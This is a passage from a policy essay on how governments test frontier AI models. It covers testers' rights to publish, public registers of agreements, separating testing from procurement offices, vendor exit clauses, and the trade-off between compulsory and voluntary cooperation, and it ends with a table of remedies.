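AISI has published harsh findings about its partners, but its public memoranda don't guarantee its right to do so. A short clause could fix this by letting the developer correct errors and ask for the removal of dangerous details, while leaving the final decision to the tester. The clause should also set a deadline. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. AISI could use a similar period and publish sooner if the flaw is already causing harm.

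Under Warner's bill, researchers using the NSA's testing facilities would face limits on publication only where necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. The word "necessary" helps the researchers, but "proprietary" could cover nearly everything about a closed model. A narrower exception, covering only details that would help someone copy the model, would protect the company just as well.

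The right also has to bind the tester's own government, because the White House stopped CAISI's reports in June. A law could require a public summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, with secret details in an annex for a congressional or parliamentary committee. Ministers might dislike this, and some developers might share less if they knew a report was coming. Less sharing would be a real drawback, but a partnership that lasts only if bad results stay secret doesn't reassure the public much.

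### Public registers

A public register of these agreements would let outsiders see how close a government and a company have become. Each entry could include the agreement's text, any money or computing power exchanged, the models the testers received, and how many days they had to test them. It could also name senior staff who moved between the two sides. Without these records, critics can't tell whether the company has undue influence over the testers, even if the testers are independent and want to prove it.

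Britain already publishes its general memoranda, so it would mainly need to publish the rest. The United States would have more to publish, because it has released neither its testing agreements nor its framework for reviewing new models.

Warner's bill would create parts of a register. Developers would have to register each frontier model before release and could declare that they had submitted it for testing, so a missing declaration would be visible. A new advisory board on AI risk would include industry experts, but all members would have to publicly disclose their relevant jobs and financial interests and stay out of decisions that would benefit them or their employers. The bill doesn't extend these conflict-of-interest rules to every government tester.

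A register of job moves requires little beyond clerical work, but it could embarrass people who have done nothing wrong. AISI needs to recruit from the companies, and the register could make those hires look suspicious. Publishing the safeguards too, such as a ban on testing a former employer's models for the first year, would help.

### Separating the tester from the buyer

Governments can reduce the conflict between testing models and buying them by giving the testers a separate budget and a head who doesn't answer to the purchasing officials. The two offices should still share results, because a department needs to know about a model's faults before it signs a contract.

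Some American proposals would bring testing and buying closer together. Transformer reports that lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, partly because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. The Pentagon has secure facilities and military expertise, but it is also a major AI customer. Warner's choice of the NSA has the same problem, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The NSA is a reasonable choice for hacking tests, since it knows a great deal about cyberattacks and can guard a model's parameters, but a civilian body should check its conclusions before the government relies on them to approve a purchase.

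Formal separation isn't always enough. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet its officials report informally to the White House. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile towards Anthropic, where Burns used to work. A fixed term and published reasons for any dismissal would make it harder to remove a director like this, but also harder to remove a bad one.

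### Contracts that a department can leave

A department that can't replace its AI supplier needs better contracts, because legal rights for testers don't reduce that dependence. It has the most power to negotiate good terms before it signs.

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the military's dependence on Palantir for the Maven Smart System, which brings together military data and recommends targets. Taxpayers paid to develop the system, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The Pentagon could replace the AI model inside Maven and still depend on Palantir for the system around it. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain such systems, and accept that this will cost more at first.

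The contract should give the department ownership of the prompts, test questions, records of use and any data prepared for the model, as well as the right to show them to a competitor. It should also require the supplier to hand everything over in a form that other software can read. The department still couldn't move a closed model to another supplier, but the next supplier wouldn't have to start again. Before signing, the department should also reject any limits on use that it can't accept, which the Pentagon didn't do with Claude.

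The White House's Office of Management and Budget gave civilian agencies similar advice in April 2025. Its memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told them to guard against dependence on one vendor through contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer, and clear pricing. Vendors also may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, which excludes the classified networks where the Pentagon relied on Claude.

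Even a good exit clause may fail if nobody has tried it. A ministry could move a few important services to its second supplier for one week a year and record what breaks. This takes staff time and may annoy users, and the main supplier may charge more for a contract that is easier to leave. But the ministry learns its real switching cost and can use it the next time it negotiates the price.

### Would compulsion make developers less candid?

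The strongest practical argument against compulsory testing is that developers would do only what the law requires. They might stop offering the extra help that Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers in 2025. A statute can require developers to hand over a document, but it can't easily make an engineer mention a worry that isn't in it. Lawyers might also check every message if its contents could lead to a fine. Christoph warns of a similar result in Europe, where paperwork could satisfy the law without producing useful safety information. Boeing withheld important facts even from a regulator with strong legal powers.

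On the other hand, developers volunteered help mostly when it suited them, and AISI lost access in 2026 even though no one broke an agreement. Compulsion matters most for a company that doesn't want to cooperate, and such a company isn't candid under a voluntary system either.

Governments can also combine voluntary cooperation with legal compulsion. The European Commission planned to continue its dialogues with developers, and if anything intensify them, after it gained the power to fine. Article 93 allows it to make a company's promise in these talks binding. Warner's bill combines compulsory access before release with a voluntary, confidential system for reporting incidents. A law could further encourage candour by reducing the penalty for a fault that the developer reports itself, as long as the developer fixes it and hasn't hidden it first.

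The best approach is probably to require a few things by law and leave the rest of the research cooperation voluntary. The law would guarantee government testers an early copy of the model, a version without safeguards, enough time to test and the right to publish. Weekly meetings and joint experiments would remain voluntary, and companies would still have reasons to take part because they benefit from the testers' skill. Some companies would do only what the law requires, but governments would at least get that much from all of them, which the voluntary agreements have not achieved.

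| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Where it exists, or who proposes it | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to test | A developer refuses access | EU, since August 2026; Warner's bill; Amodei | Needs skilled staff, and can't override another government's order |
| Duty to answer test results | Officials ignore the testers | Not in the American bills described here | May slow urgent decisions |
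| Auditors whom the developer doesn't choose | Lenient private testing | Anthropic's proposal for ratings and assignments | Needs enough qualified auditors and a neutral way to pay them |
| Equal terms for all developers | Favouritism, and an advantage for careless companies | Partly in the EU; Warner's bill | Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies |
| Right to publish | A company or government suppresses bad results | AISI often publishes, but its public memoranda don't guarantee it | Some developers may share less |
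| Public registers | Hidden refusals, payments and conflicts of interest | British memoranda are public; parts of Warner's bill | Clerical work, and possible harm to recruitment |
| Separate testing and buying offices | A customer judges its own purchase | Partly, where different departments do each job | Slower sharing of results, and no protection from political control |
| Data ownership, portability and rehearsed exit | Supplier dependence | American guidance for civilian agencies, 2025 | Staff time and perhaps higher prices |
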